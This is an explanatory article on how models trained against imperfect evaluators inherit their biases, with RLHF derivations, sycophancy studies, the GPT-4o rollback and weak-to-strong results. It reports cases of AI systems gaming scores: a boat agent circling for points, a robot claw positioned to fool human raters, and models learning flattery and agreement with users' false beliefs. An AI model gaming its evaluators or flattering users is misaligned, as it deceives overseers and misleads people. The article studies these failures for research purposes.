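# Whether a trained model inherits the biases of its evaluation function

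## Training a model against a score

In machine learning, an evaluation function scores a model's outputs during training. It may be a formula, a human rater or another model. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores are the training procedure's only information about what the designers want, so the model may learn any systematic error in them along with the intended behaviour. Developers of current language models rely heavily on this kind of training, often with scores they know are imperfect.

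### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much retold early case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever earned a high score. Most people who play the game take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting pylons along the route rather than for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where three pylons kept reappearing, and it circled there, knocking each one over just as it came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

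The *target* is what the designers want from an output, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this case, the target was racing well. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the target, here the number of pylons hit. The *evaluator* (short for evaluation function) was the game's scoring code, and the *score* was the number it gave.

Even with better design, some tasks would still need proxies. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Sometimes the target is easy to detect but so rare that an agent rewarded only for reaching it learns nothing, as with winning the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers therefore train on the game's running score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters. In other cases the target is too hard to specify, as with a suitably polite tone. The paper also points out that the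 fault in CoastRunners lay in the layout of the course as well as the points rule. With the pylons in slightly different places, or no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles.

Replacing the scoring code with a person does not make the evaluation exact. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which raters watched a robot claw from a single camera angle and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The experimenters addressed this by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth.

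### From comparisons to a trained model

The claw experiment was part of an effort to train agents on tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot easily demonstrate or write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. They fitted a function to predict these choices, then trained the agent on the function's predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

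Language-model developers adopted the method and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. It begins with a *starting model* that has already learned to continue text and then to answer questions in dialogue. The developers give this model a prompt and sample two or more answers, and a rater says which is better. They record the rater's choice but not the reason for it.

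The developers then use many such comparisons to fit a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model altered so that it outputs a single number instead of text. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))).

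Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.05 if the model scored the preferred answer three points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scored it three points below, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit.

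In the last stage the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. The reward model is trustworthy only for answers roughly like those it learned from, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the starting model, x for a prompt and y for an answer. The procedure then tries to maximise

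average of s(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the model in training gives, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability, and large when the trained model often gives answers that the starting model would rarely give. The objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence. Suppose a change to the model would raise the average score by 2 and the KL divergence from 0 to 4. The change would improve the objective only if β is below 0.5. The objective has an exact solution, which shifts the starting model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers, and shifts them further when β is smaller.

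*Optimisation pressure* means how strongly training or selection favours high scores. The symbol β always stands for the strength of the penalty, so a larger β means weaker optimisation pressure.

Some methods shorten this recipe. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with the same objective but no separate reward model. *Best-of-N* doesn't train the language model any further. It draws N answers, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score, so the pressure towards high scores grows with N. Since the model is unchanged, any bias that best-of-N introduces comes from the selection and disappears when the selection stops.

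### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

Human comparisons are slow and expensive. Lambert puts their price at a dollar or more each, compared with less than a cent for a comparison by a language model. Many developers therefore use a *judge*, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. One widely copied prompt includes an instruction not to let the order or length of the answers affect the verdict, which suggests that its designers expected these biases.

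For open-ended tasks, a judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some of its criteria can be checked almost mechanically (the answer names exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), while others require a sense of intrigue or engaging language. A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but the judge must still decide what counts as engaging.

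When answers are definitely right or wrong, a program can score them by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against tests. The developers sample many answers to each problem, move the model towards the correct ones and repeat the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training (β = 0 in the notation above). Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to scores that have become harder to exploit. These scores can still reward the wrong thing. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct result from faulty reasoning, and the scoring code in CoastRunners rewarded the wrong behaviour even though it counted pylons correctly.

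### Quality, bias and noise

One equation covers all these evaluators. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise. In the notation used from here on,

s = q + b + e.

Here q is quality, meaning how well the output meets the target. The *bias* b is the systematic part of the evaluator's error, which depends on features of the output. The *noise* e is the random part, with mean zero for any given output.

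A teacher marking essays out of ten might add a point to any long essay and also waver by half a point from day to day. A long essay that deserves 6 might then receive 7.5 on Monday and 6.5 on Thursday. If the teacher marked it afresh on many days, the wavering would cancel out and the average would settle at 7, still one point too high. Bias is the difference between that long-run average and the mark the essay deserves, and noise is the difference between a single mark and the average.

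With these definitions, the equation holds for any evaluator if quality and score are on the same scale. It becomes an empirical claim only when someone specifies which features b depends on. In ordinary training, nobody sees q, b or e separately. The training procedure receives only the teacher's score, such as 7.5.

The cases above differ in how much of the error was noise and how much was bias. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of a preference never rises above 95 percent, however large the gap in score. The raters who mistook the claw's position for a grasp showed bias, because the camera angle misled them in the same direction each time. In CoastRunners, noise was negligible and the problem was bias.

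Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while data from AI models have low noise and high bias. This may well be right as a rough guide to a typical dataset, but the claw example shows that it can fail badly for a particular feature when every rater sees the output from the same unhelpful position.

### Three senses of inheritance

To say that a model *inherits* the bias of its evaluator can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

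*Reproduction* means that the model shows the favoured feature because the score favours it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a bias to the score. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with a judge scoring its answers against rubrics. The score rose by 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. The four features were particular words, a fixed layout, phrases of blessing and self-praise. Each run used one feature and one of the two sets of tasks, which made eight settings. In six of them the model came to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following tasks and layout in the health questions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced those features too rarely for training to reinforce them. Because the experimenters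 added the bonus themselves, the path from score to behaviour is easier to trace here than in most training runs.

*Amplification* means that the trained model shows a feature more often than the starting model did. Measuring it takes only a count before training and a count after. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a starting model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". The word appeared in 19 percent of the model's answers before training on preferences and in nearly all of them afterward, whether the training used reinforcement learning or DPO. Under best-of-N, the rate rose from 20 percent with a single answer to 60 percent with N = 16. Such a rise is not enough to show that whoever compared the answers was biased toward the word. The preferences came from another language model, GPT-4.1, which chose the answer without the word 79 percent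 of the time when two answers differed mainly in whether they contained it.

A trained model can also reproduce a score's bias without amplifying it. If the starting model already writes long answers to every prompt, a score that favours length can keep them long when training would otherwise have shortened them, and the number of long answers will not change.

*Adoption* is the stronger claim that the model aims at whatever it believes the evaluator favours. Suppose a model trained on scores favouring long answers now reads in its instructions that a new grader deducts marks for length. A model that has merely reproduced the old bias will still write at length, because training strengthened that habit, whereas one that has adopted the evaluator's preferences as its aim will write briefly. The two models could give identical answers before learning of the new grader, so even a large number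 of long answers up to that point is no evidence for adoption.

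## The argument that training passes on the evaluator's bias

The argument that a trained model will inherit its evaluator's bias has four premises. They concern a single prompt and a feature that an answer to it may have, such as an opening compliment to the user.

1. The score contains a systematic error: it gives answers with the feature a bonus that their quality does not justify.
2. The starting model's answers vary in the feature, so that some have it and some do not.
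3. Training moves probability towards answers with higher scores.
4. Answers with the feature still score higher once one counts the feature's effect on quality as well as the bonus.

It follows that training makes the feature more common.

Premise 3 describes this kind of training, and premise 1 probably holds to some degree for most evaluators of open-ended text. The other two premises can fail. If the starting model never gives compliments, training may never produce one to reward, and if compliments make answers much worse, the loss of quality can outweigh the bonus. The premises also don't establish how much more common the feature will become, which depends on the training objective.

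### The exact solution

Finding the maximum of the penalised objective, average of s − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), takes only a few lines of algebra. For a given prompt, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(s/β) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

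Now put this expression for the score into the objective for an arbitrary model π. The terms in π₀ cancel and leave

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum at π = π*. The model that maximizes it therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(s/β).

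Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula from the same property of the KL divergence and traces its history. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists were using it in the 2000s, before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), rearranged it to express the score in terms of the trained model's probabilities. DPO relies on this rearrangement, so it passes on a bias in the comparisons just as a reward model would.

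The objective contains the average of the score s = q + b + e, so noise that the evaluator draws afresh each time cancels out, while quality and bias remain. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(q/β) × exp(b/β), so a point of bias has exactly the same effect as a point of quality.

Suppose 10 percent of the starting model's answers open with a compliment, the score adds b to those answers, and answers with and without compliments are otherwise equal in quality. Training multiplies the initial 1 to 9 odds of a compliment by exp(b/β). If b equals β, the odds become 2.72 to 9, so 23 percent of answers open with a compliment. If compliments also make answers worse by d, the factor becomes exp((b − d)/β).

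| Net bonus, (b − d)/β | Answers with a compliment after training |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |

A loss of quality can therefore cancel the effect of the bias, which may hide it. Training then reproduces the bias without amplifying it. For example, if a compliment lowers quality by 3β and earns a bonus of 3β, the rate of compliments stays at 10 percent, although an unbiased score would have cut it to about 0.6 percent.

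The effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to β. A bonus that raises the rate from 10 to 23 percent would raise it to 45 percent if the developers halved β. If they dropped the penalty altogether, exact optimisation would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, and in this example any positive net bonus would take the rate to 100 percent, though real training stops well before that point.

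The bonus affects best-of-N differently because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. Suppose the bonus is large enough that any answer with a compliment outscores every answer without one. Best-of-16 then returns an answer with a compliment unless all 16 draws lack one. The probability of that is 0.9 to the power of 16, or 19 percent, so the rate of compliments rises from 10 to 81 percent. A larger bonus would not raise the rate further, and a bonus too small to change which answer ranks first would have no effect.

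### When a behaviour becomes more common

Real evaluators rarely add a constant bonus to answers that are otherwise alike. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a result that holds for any pattern of scores. They define *sycophancy* as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, but the theorem covers any measurable behaviour. Their β is the inverse of the penalty strength, so the formulas below have 1/β where theirs have β.

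Let g(y) measure the behaviour, for instance 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects it. At the exact solution,

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(s/β)) / Z.

The covariance, computed over the starting model's answers, is positive when answers with a high g also tend to have a high exp(s/β). The formula holds because the average of g after training equals the starting average of g × exp(s/β), divided by Z. Since Z is the starting average of exp(s/β), subtracting the starting average of g leaves this covariance divided by Z.

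For a behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, the change simplifies to

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(s/β) among answers with and without the behaviour. The compliments offer a check. With a bonus of 3β and all other scores set to zero, m₁ is 20.1, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.91. The formula gives a rise of 59 percentage points, from 10 to 69 percent, as in the table. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always or nearly never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, has little room to become more sycophantic.

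When optimisation pressure is weak, exp(s/β) is close to 1 + s/β. The change in sycophancy is then roughly p(1 − p)/β times the *mean reward gap*, so sycophancy rises if the gap is positive. The gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones.

Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction that average scores predict, because exp(s/β) gives more and more weight to the highest scores as β falls. To put numbers on a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user and all of these score 1. Of the correcting answers, one in a hundred is excellent and scores 5, while the rest score 0. Agreeing answers then score 0.95 higher on average. At β = 2, training raises the rate of agreement from 50 to 60 percent, as the averages suggest, but at β = 0.5 it lowers the rate to 3 percent, because the few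 excellent corrections receive most of the weight. Strong optimisation can also increase agreement when correcting answers score higher on average, if a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high scores.

For best-of-N, the corresponding formula is

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. An answer at the 90th percentile has U = 0.9. As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes tiny for all but the top answers, so a behaviour spreads if it is over-represented among them. Apart from assuming that no two answers tie, this formula describes the sampling procedure exactly. The formula for training assumes that optimisation reaches the exact solution, which real training only approximates.

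### From raters' preferences to scores

A reward model can learn to give a bonus for agreement from the raters' choices it is trained to predict. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that reproduces this rate scores the agreeing answer higher by the log-odds of the preference, which is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

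Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. They prove that this average equals the mean reward gap if the raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly. A mild preference can then have a large effect. At β = 0.1, a uniform gap of 0.41 points is about four times β and raises a behaviour from 10 percent to 86 percent. At β = 1, the same gap would raise it to 14 percent.

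A reward model can score agreement lower than correction on average even when raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the tenth is obvious flattery and wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the flattering answers lose so heavily that the average log-odds, which set the average gap in reward scores, fall to −0.09.

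Real preferences also don't have to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model penalises it by 0.07. They also show that this reversal cannot happen when the raters' tilt towards agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's error. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, a tilt above 0.22 guarantees that the reward model scores agreement higher on average.

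These results assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Collecting more data brings practice closer to the first assumption, but it reduces only the noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the example of raters who work under stress. If stress persistently pushes their choices in one direction, the reward model learns that shift, even when the raters work independently. The paper proposes testing whether stress has this effect on preference data, but the reward model would learn any leaning that raters share.

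### Whether raters prefer agreement

Much of the early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used the features to predict which answer the rater had chosen, and were right for 71 percent of the pairs held back for testing. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

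Because this analysis holds truthfulness and the other features constant, it comes closer to measuring b than to measuring the net bonus b − d. The net bonus determines whether sycophancy grows, and Sharma and colleagues found mixed results on it. They tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

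Sharma and colleagues then prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers. This made the answers more truthful, but for the hardest misconceptions about 75 percent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. An evaluator that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25 percent. The reward model therefore passed on a bias even though it reduced sycophancy.

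During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, two kinds of sycophancy increased. The model more often tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. However, best-of-N with the same reward model, applied to an earlier Claude model, made the poem mistakes less common. The covariance formula allows for this difference, because the result depends on the starting model's answers as well as the score. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot have been its only source.

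More recent work makes the case against raters look weaker. Agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a rater who prefers agreement when the user is right is responding to quality. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They examined three sets of human preferences: the Anthropic data, votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

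| Comparisons | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User's factual claim is valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User's moral or interpersonal claim is invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The figures are percentage points. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers were equally agreeable. In the Anthropic data, the preference for agreement is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The Chatbot Arena votes look more like a real bias, since visitors favoured agreement most strongly where it was least deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the general claim that people teach models to flatter them. They add that a dataset full of valid claims might still teach a model that agreement is rewarded, and the model could then agree with false claims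 too. They did not test this possibility by training a model on these preferences.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions with added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers by instructing the model to support the user and 64 by instructing it to be accurate. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human preferences.

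The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the proportion was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The bias is therefore common in these reward models, but corrections scored higher on most prompts. Some of the difference in scores may also reflect style rather than agreement, because an instruction to support the user can produce warmer or more confident prose. Shapira and colleagues did not control for the length or sentiment of the answers.

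They next split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N on a separate language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on those where it scored correction higher. This supports the theory, though the test is easier to pass than it may seem, because the same reward model both measured the tilt and selected the answers. The result does show that a tilt measured on one model's instructed answers predicts how best-of-N changes another model's ordinary answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, but that comparison did not isolate the effect of the reward.

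Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied the evaluator directly in a training experiment. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and another that prioritised its opposite. The researchers did not mention sycophancy in their instructions to Claude, yet the rubric emphasising social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning against each rubric and measured how often it agreed with claims it should have challenged.

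After 1,000 steps, this inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent under the emphasised rubrics, 36.9 percent under the opposing ones and 37.9 percent under a neutral judge. It was higher under the emphasised rubric for all 20 values, and the average difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end. Only the rubric changed within each pair, so this is good evidence that the evaluator caused the difference. The effect was small, even though the researchers had chosen the values to maximise it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

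### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

If the developers know which behaviour the score favours, they can subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest correction that keeps training from making sycophancy more common. Among all models that agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the model that uncorrected training would produce. The solution is to subtract

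λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

from the score of every agreeing answer when m₁ is larger than m₀, and to change nothing otherwise. In the example of the compliments, m₁/m₀ is exp((b − d)/β), so λ comes to b − d, which is the whole of the net bonus.

The correction leaves sycophancy at its starting rate, even if an unbiased score would have reduced it. It also requires a detector that can identify when a response agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. This detector is another imperfect evaluator, and training against it may exploit its errors. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. They have not yet tested whether their minimal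 version preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty would.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

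OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

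This explanation fits the argument, in which the net bonus determines what training encourages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 3. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, flattery loses a point overall. If the two have equal weight and the bias in the user ratings stays the same, flattery gains half a point, so training encourages it instead of discouraging it.

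However, OpenAI made this diagnosis after the fact and described its conclusions as an early assessment. The update also combined several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data. OpenAI missed the problem before launch because its deployment checks did not test for sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good, and so did a small user trial, which it measured partly by the same kind of thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

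OpenAI later traced a more trivial habit to a particular reward. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began often mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of its answers but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train this personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

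OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but the creatures also became more common without that personality, by nearly the same proportion. The exact solution treats each prompt separately, so it cannot predict this. In practice, a single network answers every prompt, so a habit it learns from one set of scores can appear where no one rewarded it.

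## Which errors are passed on and which are not

The exact solution separates noise from bias because it depends only on each answer's average score. Real training uses one score at a time instead of that average, so noise has to cancel out as training proceeds. Whether a particular error cancels depends on the model being trained as well as on the evaluator.

### Why noise cancels and bias remains

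Suppose a model learns to predict an evaluator's scores, and the fitting procedure minimises the squared error. The model must make a single prediction f for all the outputs it cannot tell apart. If m is the average score of those outputs, then

average of (s − f)² = average of (s − m)² + (m − f)².

Only the last term depends on f, and it is smallest when f = m, so the model learns the average score. Since s = q + b + e and the noise e averages to zero, a model with enough data learns average quality plus average bias.

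The essay teacher described earlier wavers by half a point from day to day and adds a point to long essays. The wavering typically shifts the average by 0.25 points over 4 marks, 0.05 over 100 marks and 0.005 over 10,000 marks. The extra point for long essays does not shrink, so more data only makes the model copy the bias more exactly.

A bias can also disappear if the model does not detect the feature that triggers it. Suppose the teacher also adds half a point to essays with an odd number of words and takes half a point off the rest. This is a bias too, since re-marking would not remove it. But a model that detects only whether an essay is long will average over odd and even word counts. The table shows the result if every essay deserves 6 and the four kinds of essay are equally common.

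| Essay | Mark deserved | Teacher's average mark | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, even | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Short, odd | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Long, even | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Long, odd | 6 | 7.5 | 7 |

The mean squared error is 0.75 for the teacher's average marks and 0.5 for the model. The model learned only from the teacher but marks more accurately, because it inherits only the one of the teacher's two errors that it can represent.

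Reinforcement learning averages errors in a similar way, over many updates. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a checker that marks answers right or wrong and makes random mistakes. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones has a J of 0.5. In their mathematical model, incorrect answers die out whenever J is positive, and the noise affects only how long this takes. If J is negative, incorrect answers take over. When they trained a small language model on Python tasks with artificial noise, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

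In practice, random errors can do more harm than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one study, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark even when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30 percent of rewards flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty. The effect of the penalty follows from the exact solution, because random errors shrink the difference in average score between correct and incorrect answers, and a smaller difference shifts the model less.

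The averaging argument also requires errors that vary each time an answer is checked. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) draw new noise each time a prompt comes up, so they do not cover a checker that consistently misjudges the same kinds of answer. The argument does not apply to picking the highest-scoring of many answers either, because this favours answers whose scores were raised by error.

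### Students that outperform their supervisors

OpenAI researchers found a large-scale counterpart of the essay example in 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and let a small model stand in for the people. They trained this weak supervisor on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. To find out what the student could have achieved, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

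PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The PGR (performance gap recovered) is the share of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes, where the ceiling is a copy of the student model trained on correct labels. In one experiment on classifying images, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent and the ceiling 74.9 percent, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42 percent. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

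The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied widely by task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; above 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer raters prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% |

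Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. Results were poorest on predicting preferences, which is the job of a reward model. When the size gap between student and supervisor was largest, adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, but no method worked well on every task.

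The students also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than its accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the data once. Stopping each run at its best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points for preferences and 15 for the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data a student would imitate its supervisor perfectly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small networks. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can then make the student worse.

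### Errors a student can represent

Supervisors with the same number of errors can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues showed this by fitting simple classifiers to a language model's internal representation of science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly and improved on it very little. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, with the same error rate, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate, the student roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, because it learned the supervisor's systematic errors but not the random ones.

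Training whole language models produced the same contrast. Students picked up the errors much faster when the wrong labels were all on the longest examples than when a weak model produced them. In an extreme test, each prompt included the supervisor's label, so the student could copy it without learning anything about the task. The average PGR under ordinary training fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

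A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's improvement to its failure to copy. For squared error, and a student able to represent the truth,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels after training. In the essay example, the model always differs from the teacher's average mark by half a point, so the misfit is 0.25, which equals the teacher's error of 0.75 minus the model's error of 0.5. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification. Computing the misfit doesn't require correct labels, but checking whether the student can represent the truth is hard without them.

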